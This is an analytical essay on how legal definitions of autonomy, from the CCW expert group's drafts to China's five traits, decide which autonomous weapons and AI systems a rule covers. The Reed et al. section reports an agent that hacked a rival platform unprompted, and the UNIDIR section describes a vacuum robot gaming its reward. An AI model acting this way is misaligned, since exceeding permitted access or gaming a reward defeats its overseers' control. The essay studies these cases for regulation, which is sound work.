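# Definitions of autonomy that require departure from human goals, and whether they leave obedient AI systems unregulated

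## How a definition decides which machines a rule reaches

In rules for weapons and artificial intelligence, autonomy is a legal category as well as a technical property, and the duties in a rule apply only to the machines that fit its definition. Many official definitions count a machine as autonomous if it can carry out its task without human intervention while it runs, whoever chose the task. Others also require the machine to go beyond what its makers or users intended, for instance by learning abilities nobody foresaw, setting its own objectives or escaping control.

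Suppose a commander sends two drones against an enemy air-defence position. Neither has a radio link, so nobody can intervene after launch. The first, the obedient drone, carries a target list with one entry, a particular type of radar. It searches its assigned area, finds the radar and destroys it, as ordered. The second, the list-changing drone, leaves with a list that contains only fuel trucks. Its software keeps learning in flight and adds that type of radar to the list, and the drone destroys one in the same way.

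Both drones have *operational autonomy*, the ability to carry out a task without human intervention while it runs. Only the list-changing drone shows *goal departure*, behaviour outside the goals or limits that a responsible human intended. The US military defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by ...", and a United States paper for the UN talks on autonomous weapons repeats this definition. Both drones fit it, but a definition that required goal departure would cover only the list-changing drone. Official tests of that kind exist. For example, one of China's five traits of an unacceptable weapon is that it learns on its own and expands its functions beyond human expectations.

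Calling a system "obedient" means only that it did what it was ordered to do. If the commander had put a hospital on the list, the drone would have been just as obedient in destroying it.

### Three places for the same words

A test like "changes its own target list" can stand in three places in a rule. In the *scope term* it decides which machines the rule applies to at all. In a *prohibition* it marks what nobody may build or use. In an *operating requirement* it names something that users must ensure whenever they field a machine the rule covers. An invented agreement with three articles shows how much hangs on the place:

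- Article 1. This agreement applies to autonomous weapons, meaning weapons that select and strike targets without human intervention.
- Article 2. No state may use an autonomous weapon against people.
- Article 3. Whoever uses an autonomous weapon must first test it in realistic conditions, limit where and for how long it operates, and keep a record of every strike.

The agreement as written covers both drones. Its drafters could add the words "changes its own target list without human approval" to just one article, as a further condition in Article 1, a second ban in Article 2, or something users must prevent under Article 3.

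| Where the words go | Obedient drone | List-changing drone |
|---|---|---|
| Article 1, scope term | Outside the agreement: no ban on striking people, no tests, limits or records | Inside the agreement, and lawful against objects if the user meets Article 3 |
| Article 2, prohibition | Lawful against objects if the user meets Article 3 | Unlawful to use at all |
| Article 3, operating requirement | Lawful against objects if the user meets Article 3, including the duty to keep the list fixed | Unlawful to use until someone locks the list or puts changes under human approval |

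If the scope term includes the requirement to depart from human goals, the obedient drone is exempt from every article, including the ban on striking people, which has nothing to do with target lists. The requirement also doesn't ban the behaviour that prompted it, because a drone that changes its target list only becomes subject to regulation. Anyone mainly worried about machines that rewrite their orders would do better to put the requirement in Article 2.

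The narrow version of Article 1 also creates a practical difficulty. Under it, a user who claims that a drone never alters its list is also claiming to have no duty to test the drone, and testing is how anyone would find out whether the drone does alter it. If the words are in Article 3, the user has to test the drone either way.

Where the drafters put the words matters less when a rule contains little else. If the agreement consisted of a single ban on list-changing weapons, the words would have the same effect in the definition as in the ban, because there would be no other article to apply to the obedient drone. A narrow definition therefore opens a gap only to the extent that the rule contains other duties that should apply to the excluded machines.

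A broad definition can also make a strict rule harder to agree on. *What are LAWS?*, a page by the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs, counts landmines, missile-defence systems and sentry systems among the weapons with autonomous functions, and notes that such weapons need not contain any AI. Loitering munitions, which circle over an area until an operator or an onboard sensor finds a target, date from the 1980s. States that rely on these weapons have an obvious reason to resist a definition that covers them, or to accept it only if the resulting duties are light. They might accept a stricter ban if the definition were narrower.

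### The convention and its expert group

The main forum for this argument is the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty that opened for signature in 1981 and now has 128 parties. Its five protocols each cover a particular kind of weapon or its remnants, and the parties can add more. They decide by consensus, so in practice one objecting state can stop a decision. Carnegie Council's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* contrasts this with the UN General Assembly, where a majority is enough.

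The Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), which is open to all the parties, does the detailed work on lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS). It has struggled with definitions from the start. *Failure to define killer robots means failure to regulate them*, an analysis from the Danish Institute for International Studies (DIIS), reports that disagreement about the meaning of autonomy took up most of the group's first meeting in 2017. Some delegations started from the relationship between operator and weapon, and others from the tasks that a weapon performs unaided. The United Kingdom started from the sophistication of the whole system, and reserved "autonomous" for machines that could understand higher-level intent. DIIS objected that no such machine existed, so the British approach pushed the debate into the future and passed over the weapons already in use. This was the earliest case at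 the GGE of a definition leaving out existing machines, although the British test required understanding rather than disobedience.

The United States at first thought the GGE on LAWS could do without a working definition because the law of war applies to every weapon. It conceded in a later paper that delegations had different expectations about the outcome because they had not agreed on which weapons were under discussion. By December 2025 the group's running draft, the *Rolling text* (2025), had provisional consensus on wording that describes a system that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without intervention. Sari (2026), a working paper on the duty to verify targets, compares the chair's similar formula with those of the US military and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC). All of them refer to selecting and engaging targets without human intervention, and none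 of the core phrases mentions disobedience. The group's final 2026 wording is also based on what a system is capable of doing.

### The law that applies already

International humanitarian law (IHL), the law that governs conduct in armed conflict, binds the people who use either drone, however a future agreement defines autonomy. The four IHL rules relevant here appear in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions.

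*Distinction* requires the parties to a conflict to tell civilians from combatants and civilian objects from military objectives, and to direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives. *Proportionality* forbids an attack if the attacker should expect civilian harm that is excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage. *Precautions* include doing everything feasible to verify a target, choosing means that limit civilian harm, and calling off an attack once it becomes clear that the target is not military. *Weapons review*, under Article 36, requires a state that develops or acquires a new weapon to determine whether international law would forbid its use in some or all circumstances.

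These rules apply differently to the two drones, even though both destroy the same type of radar. The commander of the obedient drone could check before launch that such radars were military objectives and that no clinic stood beside them. Nobody made that check for the list-changing drone, because nobody knew that the radar would become a target. Its weapons review is also in doubt if the reviewers examined software that has since changed. But a commander who sends an obedient drone against a hospital breaks the rule of distinction, and the drone's obedience is no defence. NPR's *Killer robots* (2026) quotes the ICRC's legal adviser Georgia Hinds as saying that the commander stays responsible for the lawfulness of the force and that nobody can hold a machine to account for a violation.

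Existing law is therefore the most obvious reply to the worry about obedient weapons, but it does not bind all states equally. The United States, Israel and Türkiye are not parties to Additional Protocol I, although much of what it says about distinction and proportionality binds all states as customary law. At the GGE's last session in September 2026, Türkiye stated for the record that it would review weapons in line with its own obligations, according to an automatic United Nations transcript.

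### Two tiers

Most proposals for new rules would prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest, which diplomats call the *two-tier approach*. Three of the CCW's five protocols already mix bans with restrictions, according to Bruun's (2024) study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, *Towards a Two-Tiered Approach to Regulation of Autonomous Weapon Systems*. States still disagree about how to divide the tiers. In the version Bruun adopts, the upper tier bans types and uses of autonomous weapons that would be unlawful in all circumstances, and the lower tier sets limits and requirements for all others. A rival version bans "fully" autonomous weapons and regulates "partially" autonomous ones.

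In either version, "the others" are only the weapons that the scope term covers. Suppose "fully autonomous" means a weapon that departs from human goals, and "partially autonomous" means one that selects and strikes targets unaided but as ordered. The obedient drone then falls in the lower tier, and its users have duties. But if the whole instrument applies only to weapons that depart from human goals, it doesn't cover the obedient drone at all.

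The GGE's draft report of July 2026 illustrates the three places. According to the ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), paragraph 25 characterised the weapons, paragraphs 31 to 34 contained prohibitions, and paragraphs 36, 38 and 39 set requirements for human judgement and control, testing and predictability. The draft banned the use of a weapon whose effects in attack its users could not anticipate and limit as IHL requires. A drone that rewrites its own target list would be hard to reconcile with that ban and the predictability requirement. The draft thus dealt with unforeseen behaviour through its prohibitions and requirements, and left the scope term broad enough to cover both drones.

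The ICRC called the characterisation the foundation for every later provision and warned against narrowing it. It also wanted to add a ban on autonomous weapons that target people and a rule limiting targets to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. Neither depends on whether the weapon obeys, so a drone that hunted soldiers exactly as ordered would violate the proposed ban if the characterisation covered it.

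### From 2013 to the Review Conference of November 2026

The talks go back to a 2013 report by Christof Heyns, then the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions. UNODA's *Timeline of LAWS in the CCW* lists three informal meetings from 2014 to 2016, the 2016 decision to create the GGE, eleven guiding principles in 2019, and a twenty-day session in 2021 that produced no substantive report. In 2023 the parties told the group to formulate elements of an instrument without prejudging its legal nature. According to its chair, in the transcript of a preparatory meeting for the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, the group spent thirty days of formal meetings on the task over three years and adopted its report by consensus on 4 September 2026. The Review Conference met in Geneva from 16 to 21 November 2026. It gave the GGE a mandate to elaborate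 an instrument in 2027 and 2028, but did not decide whether the instrument will be legally binding.

Around 100 countries had wanted legally binding rules soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to the Reuters report in The News International's *'Killer robots'* (2026). Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed opening negotiations before the meeting, according to the Associated Press report in ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). NPR reported that Russia held up the first day by objecting to the agenda, and the United States then proposed five years of discussion towards non-binding guidelines. Russia says that existing law fully covers these weapons and that nobody has made a convincing case for more, a position its delegate had repeated in September.

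On the last night, the draft mandate lost some words that bear on the two-tier approach. Løvold (2026) tracks the changes hour by hour in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, though his judgement of the result is partisan because he writes for Lex International, a group that campaigns for a treaty. By his account, a draft at about two in the morning would have had states "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the reference to prohibitions and restrictions was gone. The mandate therefore does not commit states to either tier. The scope term may also change, because a state that accepts a broad definition in a report may want a narrower one in a treaty. Türkiye stated in September that it regards the group's characterisation as descriptive and without prejudice to later understandings.

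### Beyond weapons

The same choice arises for *frontier AI*, the most capable current general-purpose models, such as those of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. These models can work through long tasks on a computer with little supervision, and one that breaks into a hospital's network because its user told it to is as obedient as the drone with the radar on its list. Much of the concern in this field is about *loss of control*, in which humans can no longer reliably direct, correct or shut down a system. Rules for frontier AI do not have to use that concern to decide which models they cover. The European Union's AI Act, for example, covers models based on their capabilities and the computing power used to train them, and includes loss of control among the risks that developers then assess.

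A definition that counts a machine as autonomous only when it departs from human goals appears to leave out capable machines that faithfully pursue harmful human goals. Whether those machines go unregulated depends on whether the rule's other articles, or the laws that already bind their users, cover them.

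## What autonomy can mean, from acting unaided to abandoning a goal

Engineers, philosophers and diplomats use "autonomy" for at least five properties. Only one of them is disobedience, which distinguishes the drone that changes its list from the one that obeys.

- *Acting without intervention* is the operational autonomy that both drones have.
- *Choosing the means* is working out how to reach a goal that someone else has set, for example which route to fly or which steps a programming job needs.
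- *Goal autonomy* is the ability to set or change one's own goals, rather than only choose the means to goals set by others.
- *In-use learning* is change in a system's behaviour through learning after its owners have put it into operation.
- *Goal departure* is behaviour outside what a responsible human intended.

Acting without intervention and choosing the means often go together, but one can occur without the other. A landmine explodes without anyone's help but chooses nothing. A navigation app chooses which routes to offer, but the driver picks one and follows it.

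Goal departure is the only one of these meanings that inspecting the machine alone cannot reveal. If the commander had told the list-changing drone to add any air-defence radar it came across, the software, the flight and the explosion would have been the same, but the drone would have been following its orders.

### Learning, self-set goals and disobedience come apart

A machine can learn, form goals of its own or stop obeying without doing the other two, as some quite simple machines show.

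*A Formal Framework for Agency and Autonomy* (Luck and d'Inverno, 1995) describes an imaginary robot that fits tyres on a car production line. It has three drives: achievement, which means fitting tyres; hunger, which means keeping its power up; and self-preservation. When its battery runs low, it can drop the goal of fitting tyres and generate the goal of recharging. If it is about to overheat, it can decide to pause. It has goal autonomy because nobody orders it to do either. But it need not learn anything on the job, and it does what the factory wants, since a robot that stops to recharge is more useful than one that runs out of power partway through a car.

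A radar-hunting drone shows learning without the other two if it discovers in flight how a worn propeller affects its steering and corrects for it. Its behaviour changes after launch, but its target stays the same. UNIDIR's *The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2017), a primer that the UN's disarmament research institute wrote for the GGE, distinguishes systems that learn from a fixed set of data and then stay "frozen" from systems that keep learning while in use. A system that keeps learning soon differs from the one its owners tested, even if it only ever attacks targets on its list.

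The same primer gives an autonomous vacuum cleaner as an example of goal departure. Its designers reward it for picking up dirt, so it dumps the dirt out and picks it up again, indefinitely, to get more reward. If the makers froze its software before selling it, the machine learns nothing in the home. Nor did it choose its goal. The makers wrote the goal so badly that pursuing it leads away from what they intended. Ordinary malfunctions also count as goal departure. A missile that hits the wrong ship because of a faulty sensor has departed from its operator's goal without learning anything or forming a goal of its own.

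The tyre robot, the drone with the worn propeller and the vacuum cleaner each have exactly one of these properties, so none of the properties implies another. The choice between "and" and "or" therefore matters to a drafter. A rule about machines that learn, set their own goals *and* exceed their orders would cover none of the three, while the same rule with "or" would cover them all.

### Control over the method and control over the goal

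In *Guarantees for Autonomy in Cognitive Agent Architecture* (1995), the cognitive scientist Cristiano Castelfranchi drew the basic scholarly distinction between executive autonomy, roughly carrying out a task by oneself, and motivational autonomy, roughly having one's own reasons to act. He also argued that autonomy is relational, meaning that an agent is autonomous *from* someone or something with regard to a particular goal and may be dependent in other respects.

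A few years later Falcone and Castelfranchi, in *Levels of Delegation and Levels of Help for Agents with Adjustable Autonomy*, developed this into a theory of delegation. A client hands a contractor a task, which consists of an action and the state of the world that the action should produce. In *closed* delegation the client specifies the action completely and the contractor only executes it. In *open* delegation the client may specify just the result and leave the contractor to find an action that produces it. An agent with executive autonomy may decide only how to carry out a fully specified plan. One with planning autonomy may choose its own plan for a given goal, and one with goal autonomy may have or find its own goals. Falcone and Castelfranchi set goal autonomy aside because they were interested in agents that serve a client.

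They regard some openness as unavoidable. People often delegate because they lack up-to-date local knowledge, and any agent acting at a distance must at least monitor and adjust what it is doing. The obedient drone's orders specify the target but leave the route open.

Their account of *help* complicates the idea of obedience. A contractor gives literal help when it does exactly what the client delegated. It gives "critical help" when it achieves the result by a different action, and "hyper-critical help" when it neither performs the action nor fully achieves the result, because it is serving an interest the client forgot to consider. For example, a drone ordered to destroy a radar on a hill might detect that its own side has just captured the hill, and fly home. It would have abandoned its order but served its commander's interests. Whether that counts as goal departure depends on whether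 one compares its behaviour with the order or with the purpose behind it.

Falcone and Castelfranchi accept that the better an agent is at solving problems and choosing between alternatives, the less passively "obedient" it is, and the more likely its behaviour is to differ from what the client delegated. Even well-meant initiative can wreck a plan that involves other agents, or exceed what the agent's role allows. So freedom to choose the means doesn't entail departing from the goal, but it does make departure more likely, and regulating that freedom will also cover many of the departures.

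Having goals of one's own doesn't entail disobedience either. Castelfranchi (2011), in *Goals Ontology & Dynamics in Mind & Society*, calls goal autonomy the complete form of autonomy, "not just 'executive' autonomy", but insists that a self-motivated agent need not be selfish. It can *adopt* another's goal, coming to have it because it believes the other does. Its motive may be altruism, payment or a shared interest. Most employees, for example, have plans of their own and still do what the job requires.

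### The demand for self-made goals

Luck and d'Inverno defined autonomy more strictly, using a three-tier hierarchy written in Z, a formal language for specifying software. An *object* is anything with a set of possible actions and a set of perceivable features. An *agent* is an object with at least one goal, where a goal is a state of affairs to bring about in the environment. An *autonomous agent* is an agent with at least one motivation, meaning a desire or preference that can generate goals. Greed, for example, is a motivation that might generate the goal of robbing a bank.

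Agency requires very little. A coffee cup is an object that becomes a person's agent for storing coffee when that person fills it. It can never be autonomous, because it can't generate a goal. The argument for requiring motivations is that a chain of agents, each taking its goals from another, must start with something that produces goals from within.

On this view autonomy is all or nothing. The obedient drone is an agent but not an autonomous one, however long it flies without a radio link, whereas the American military classifies it as autonomous. Luck, d'Inverno and Munroe, in *Autonomy*, later acknowledged that researchers were using two different concepts: independence, which comes in degrees and falls as an agent relies more on others, and the ability to generate goals. They preferred the second in theory but conceded that independence is a useful approximation in practice, since engineers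 can measure and adjust it.

The stricter concept is difficult to apply to machines. The tyre robot generates the goal of recharging from its "hunger", but engineers installed the hunger. The theory traces borrowed goals back to motivations and doesn't cover where the motivations came from, whereas Castelfranchi's list of the origins of goals includes fixed motives built in by a designer. Whether a machine's goals are its own therefore depends partly on how far back one looks, and a regulator who used goal autonomy to define which systems a rule covers would have to decide how far back to go.

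Luck and his colleagues also appeal to the word's Greek roots, "self" and "law", and the best-known version of that idea is Immanuel Kant's. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kant's Moral Philosophy* explains that for Kant a rational will is autonomous in that it is the author of the law that binds it. That law is the fundamental principle of morality, so autonomy in this sense demands much more than picking one's own targets. Neither a person ruled by hunger nor the tyre robot has it.

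Kantian autonomy is also different from disobedience. An agent that had it might refuse an order to bomb a hospital because the order is wrong, and might carry out a lawful order because it judged the order right. A drone that adds radars to its list through a quirk of its learning software has disobeyed, but it hasn't given itself a law. Anyone who defends a goal-departure test by saying that real autonomy means self-government is therefore relying on a concept that this drone doesn't satisfy.

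### Oversight, solutions and mandates

Recent writers on AI agents mostly treat autonomy as separate from where a system's goals come from. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, adapt the scale that engineers use for self-driving cars. Their levels measure how far a system can act without direction or oversight from its *principal*, the person or body on whose behalf it acts.

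| Level | What the system can do |
|---|---|
| A.0, none | Act only as the principal dictates |
| A.1, restricted | Carry out one automated task, while the principal directly oversees everything else |
| A.2, partial | Carry out a range of tasks, while the principal stays ready to take over |
| A.3, intermediate | Do most tasks independently, with input from the principal on critical decisions |
| A.4, high | Do everything itself in certain circumstances, with oversight outside them |
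| A.5, full | Do everything without oversight or control |

Goal complexity has a separate scale, from GC.0 for an entity with no goal to GC.5. Only a system at GC.5 can generate its own goal structures without limit. A drone that has no radio link and hunts one type of radar would rank near the top for autonomy and near the bottom for goal complexity.

In discussing governance, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel tie the need for safety checks and monitoring to a system's independence. Because full autonomy means the principal has lost control, they consider it undesirable unless the system's effects are contained and its capabilities are limited and well aligned. This concern applies even to an agent that has so far done exactly what its principal wanted.

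In *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) make a similar division in different terms. With *agentic AI*, meaning language-model-based systems that plan and act, only the human user has "goal autonomy". The AI has "solution autonomy", the freedom to decide how to reach the user's goal and to revise its approach as information comes in, which Falcone and Castelfranchi call planning autonomy. Reed and his colleagues warn that an agent with solution autonomy can still bypass limits that obstruct its goal, and they cite a July 2026 report in *The Times* about an OpenAI agent that hacked a rival platform by itself. That would be goal departure by a system that had not set its own goals.

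They also write that there is "clearly no regulatory difficulty" if an AI does what its user wanted and expected. This suggests that obedient systems need no new rules, at least in the areas they studied. In data protection, financial services and online platforms, the law already places duties on the user. A bank that tells its AI agent to mislead customers breaks the rules itself, and a regulator can easily find it. The reasoning is weaker for users whom nobody supervises, and weaker still for those who intend to break the law and don't expect to be caught.

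Ferreira (2026), in *When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, classifies agents by whether anyone holds a *mandate* over them, and rejects the origin of their goals as a test. A mandate is an authorisation that defines what the agent may do on a person's behalf and that the person can revoke. An agent under a mandate is "delegated", and an agent without one is "autonomous", even if its goals originally came from outside. A coding agent working on a developer's task is delegated, while an agent that learns a game by playing against itself is autonomous. Owning an agent and being able to switch it off is separate from holding a mandate over it.

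Under this theory, a commander who revokes an obedient drone's mandate after launch would turn it from delegated to autonomous in mid-flight, if it counts as an agent at all. If the drone has no radio link, the commander cannot send it the change, so its software and behaviour would stay the same. Ferreira's categories, designed mainly with personal assistants in mind, are more useful for deciding who answers for an agent than for deciding which weapons a state should test before launch.

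### Twelve official definitions and a proposed replacement

Governments have combined these properties differently. Taddeo and Blanchard (2022), in *A Comparative Analysis of the Definitions of Autonomous Weapons Systems*, collected twelve definitions that states, NATO and the ICRC used between 2012 and 2020. They identified four recurring aspects: autonomy, the capacity to adapt, human control, and the purpose of use. All twelve definitions refer to autonomy, but some mean the absence of human intervention and others the absence of any human control. Only the French and Chinese definitions emphasise learning. The Canadian, German, Israeli and British definitions name no specific purpose, while the American, Dutch, Norwegian, Swiss and ICRC definitions refer to selecting and attacking targets.

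The four aspects do not include departing from human goals. China's phrase about exceeding human expectations falls under the capacity to adapt. That is a fair label for how a weapon might come to exceed expectations, but it puts learning and departing from goals in the same category.

Taddeo and Blanchard share DIIS's objection to definitions that only imaginary machines could meet, and add that a state can renounce such machines without giving anything up. They also want to separate autonomy from control. A weapon that needs no human intervention can still be under human control, because people decide where to send it and for what task, and can keep a way to stop it. States can then decide separately how much control people should keep, however capable the machines become.

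Their own definition, which they describe as value-neutral, has five parts.

- The weapon is an artificial agent that can "change its own internal states to achieve a given goal" in a changing environment, without the direct intervention of another agent. An internal state is the system's configuration at a particular moment. For a drone, one state might be "searching" and another "attacking".
- It "may also" have some ability to change its own *transition rules*, which determine how it passes from one state to the next. "Attack when the signal matches radar type A" is a rule of this kind, and a drone that learns to attack type B as well has changed it.
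- Someone deploys it to exert kinetic force, which means physical force, on an object or a person. This leaves out software that only damages data.
- To that end it can "identify, select or attack" the target without another agent's intervention. Because of the "or", this is broader than the American "select and engage". Read literally, it covers a weapon that does only one of these things unaided.
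- It can operate with or without some form of human control, so a weapon under supervision is still an autonomous weapon.

The first part separates autonomous weapons from merely automatic ones. Taddeo and Blanchard took it from Falcone and Castelfranchi's later work and from a 2004 paper by the philosophers Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders. Both weapons that follow fixed rules and weapons that learn can satisfy this part. Because the goal is "given", a perfectly obedient weapon fits the definition.

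The optional part about transition rules is hard to apply to neural networks. Taddeo and Blanchard count a network's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, as part of its internal state. But they also treat learning as a change of rules, and a network learns by changing its weights. The same event can therefore count as either kind of change, depending on how closely one looks. This does little harm while the ability to change rules is optional, because no weapon's status depends on it. If a treaty made that ability a requirement for autonomy, manufacturers would have a reason to argue that their products only change state.

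### Five test cases

The differences between definitions are easier to see on fixed examples. In each of these, nobody intervenes once the system is running.

- *A landmine* explodes when something heavy enough presses on its plate.
- *A loitering munition that hunts radars* is a weapon like the obedient drone, with fixed software and one type of radar on its list.
- *A drone swarm* receives its commander's intent, a short statement of the result that the commander wants and the limits that apply: keep enemy vehicles off a bridge until dawn, and strike nothing in the village. The drones divide up the work among themselves.
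- *A drone that learns in flight* widens its own set of targets without approval, as the list-changing drone did.
- *A software agent* spends several days rewriting a large program in another programming language, as its user asked, and stops when the new version works.

| Case | Acts without intervention | Chooses the means | Sets its own goals | Learns in use | Departs from human goals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
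| Landmine | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Radar-hunting munition | Yes | A little: its path and the moment of attack | No | No | No |
| Swarm with commander's intent | Yes | Yes | No, unless interpreting a vague order counts | No | Not while it stays within the order |
| Drone that learns in flight | Yes | Yes | Only if the target list is its goal and not a means | Yes | Yes |
| Software agent | Yes | Yes | No | Only through the notes it keeps | No |

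All five act without intervention, but only one departs from human goals. None is a clear example of goal autonomy, which suggests that a scope term based on it would cover very little.

Several entries are open to argument. UNIDIR reports that some people call landmines autonomous because no human controls when they go off. The institute itself holds that a mine doesn't "decide" anything, and Taddeo and Blanchard likewise class it as automatic, since it has no goal and only reacts to a trigger. The "no" under goal departure applies even to a mine that kills a child, though that may look wrong. The mine exploded under a certain weight, as its makers built it to do, and whoever laid it could have foreseen that the weight might be a child's.

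For the swarm, it is hard to separate choosing means from setting goals. If the drones decide to block a road north of the bridge, they have set a subgoal that serves the commander's purpose. The vaguer the order, the more of the goal the drones supply themselves. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel place the ability to interpret underspecified objectives at the same level as the ability to generate goals, GC.5, which suggests how close the two can be. UNIDIR also warns that swarms are prone to *emergent behaviour*, patterns that arise from the interaction of many units and that a commander may be unable to control. A swarm could therefore depart from its orders even if no single drone had learned anything or changed its goal. The institute also points out a possible loophole, in which no single component can select and attack a target but the combination can.

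Whether the learning drone sets its own goals depends on how one describes its orders. If its goal was to destroy fuel trucks, it gave itself a new goal when it added radars to its target list. If its goal was to weaken the enemy's defences and the list was only a means, it changed the means and kept the goal. It departed from human goals on either description, because the list also limited what it was allowed to attack.

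The software agent's behaviour may shift during a job even though its model stays the same, because the agent reads its own notes and the results of its earlier steps. Reed and his colleagues borrow the term "runtime behavioural drift" for such shifts. A rule about learning systems would have to state whether this drift counts as learning, or developers could avoid the rule by storing what an agent has learned in a text file.

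Taddeo and Blanchard's definition leaves out the landmine, which is automatic, and the software agent, which exerts no physical force. It covers the other three, and it covers the radar-hunting munition on the same terms as the drone that rewrites its list.

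## China's five traits of an unacceptable weapon

For Taddeo and Blanchard, an autonomous weapon may or may not be able to change its own rules. China proposes an international ban that would apply only to weapons with five traits, one of which is a similar ability. The other four are lethality, no human intervention, the impossibility of stopping the weapon, and indiscriminate killing. The wording has hardly changed since 2018, but China first used the list to define LAWS and now uses it to specify which weapons to ban, which changes the status of an obedient weapon.

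### From a definition to a ban

China had not yet listed the five traits when it wrote to the CCW's Fifth Review Conference in *The position paper submitted by the Chinese delegation* (2016). It argued that states had to define LAWS before discussing anything else, and that they first had to settle how to measure levels of autonomy, how autonomy differs from automation and remote control, and what role humans must play. China wanted that role strictly defined and dismissed "human judgement" and "meaningful human control" as vague.

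China otherwise criticized these weapons strongly. It doubted that they could tell soldiers from civilians, said they could not make proportionate decisions, and warned that they would make wars cheaper and easier to start. It argued that national weapons reviews could not resolve these concerns because they vary from state to state and are not legally binding. It therefore supported a binding protocol similar to the CCW's Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons.

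The five traits appeared in a second position paper in April 2018. Kania (2018), in *China's Strategic Ambiguity and Shifting Approach to Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, quotes them and notes that this paper no longer called for a protocol. A few days later, on 13 April, the Chinese delegation told the GGE that it wanted a protocol prohibiting the use of fully autonomous weapons. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2018), a coalition that lobbies for a treaty, added China to its list of countries calling for a ban, which grew from 22 to 26 that week. But the Chinese ban would cover only use, so states could still develop the weapons. Kania reports that the Chinese air force released details of a contest for fully autonomous drone swarms on the same day as the delegation's statement.

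In 2018 the five traits defined LAWS in general. In the hypothetical three-article agreement, they would have been in Article 1, which sets the scope. A weapon that lacked any one of them was not a LAWS, so no rule about LAWS would have applied to it.

China moved the list to Article 2 in its *Working paper on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022). The paper divided autonomous weapons into "unacceptable" ones, which states should prohibit, and "acceptable" ones, which they should regulate. The five traits described only the unacceptable ones. China suggested that the overall discussion focus much more broadly on autonomous weapons platforms that carry a lethal payload. The obedient drone was not a LAWS by the 2018 list, but it falls within this broader focus. China added that its two categories left the definition of LAWS open.

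China said it drew the ban narrowly because autonomy in some parts of the "killing chain", which runs from observation through orientation and decision to action, need not make a weapon indiscriminate. It said a general prohibition could therefore weaken legitimate defence and even limit peaceful use of the technology.

### What each trait requires

- *Lethality* means a sufficient lethal charge and the means to use it. Both radar-hunting drones qualify, since an explosive that destroys a radar can also kill its crew. An unarmed reconnaissance drone doesn't, however autonomous it is.
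- *Autonomy* means the "absence of human intervention and control during the entire process" of a task. This is stricter than operational autonomy, because it requires the absence of control as well as of intervention. Nobody can intervene once the obedient drone is in the air, but its commander chose the target and the search area. If those choices count as control, few weapons would ever have this trait.
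- *Impossibility of termination* means that there is no way to end the operation once it has started. A drone without a radio link seems to qualify. It may not if it carries a timer that makes it land after an hour, because China doesn't specify whether a person has to be able to stop the weapon.
- *Indiscriminate killing* means that the weapon kills and maims "regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets". Read literally, this demands more than the law of war does. A drone that attacked every vehicle except those of its own side would be unlawful because it ignored the difference between civilians and soldiers, yet it would still be choosing between targets.
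- *Evolution* means that the device learns by itself through contact with its environment and expands its functions and capabilities beyond human expectations.

None of the five test cases has all the traits.

| Case | Lethality | Autonomy | Cannot be stopped | Kills regardless of target | Evolution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landmine | Yes | Yes, unless choosing where to lay it counts as control | Arguable: nobody can recall it, but a deminer can disarm it | Yes, anyone heavy enough | No |
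| Radar-hunting munition | Yes | Yes, unless setting the target list counts as control | Yes, if it has no radio link or timer | No | No |
| Swarm with commander's intent | Yes | Yes, unless the order counts as control | Only if the commander cannot recall it | No, it spares the village | No |
| Drone that learns in flight | Yes | Yes, unless the original list counts as control | Yes, if it has no radio link or timer | No, it attacks only what is on its list | Probably |
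| Software agent | No | Yes, unless the user's instructions count as control | No, the user can switch it off | No | No |

The learning drone comes closest to being banned. It changes its own target list and nobody can call it back, but it still falls outside the ban because it distinguishes radars from everything else.

### One missing trait is enough

In paragraph 12 of the paper, China argues that weapons "with all of the five characteristics" are clearly "anti-human". It says states could work towards a legal instrument to prohibit them, following the example of the blinding-laser protocol.

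Suppose the learning drone keeps adding to its list until the list includes everything that moves. It would then have all five traits, and the proposed instrument would prohibit it. Because a weapon must have all five to be prohibited, any one of four modifications would make the drone permissible again.

- The manufacturer adds a radio link and an off switch. There is now a way to end the operation, even if the commander never uses it. An enemy who jams the link would disable the switch, but China's wording doesn't address a switch that works only some of the time.
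- An operator has to approve the drone's entry into each new area. The human is then absent from most of the task but not from the "entire process".
- The software makes the drone spare vehicles marked with a red cross. It still kills everyone else, but no longer regardless of the target.
- The manufacturer freezes the software before launch, and the commander puts everything that moves on the list. The drone does the same killing, but now it has learned nothing and surprised nobody.

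The last modification makes the disobedient weapon obedient but saves no lives, and the proposed ban no longer applies. The law of war would still forbid using the frozen drone in this way, but a state that wanted the new instrument to forbid it too would have to drop evolution from the list of conditions.

China's text leaves some room for a broader reading. Under paragraph 11, the characteristics of unacceptable weapons "should include but not limited to" the five. The five may be examples, in which case a weapon might be unacceptable because it had only some of them, or others that China didn't list. But the phrase may instead mean that states can add more conditions. If a weapon has to meet every condition, each addition narrows the ban.

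Paragraph 12 leaves open whether weapons with only four of the five traits are acceptable. China could consistently treat weapons with all five as the clearest cases in a larger unacceptable group. However, it proposed a ban only on weapons with all five, so the ban would not cover a weapon that lacks one trait, even if that weapon is still "unacceptable" in some looser sense.

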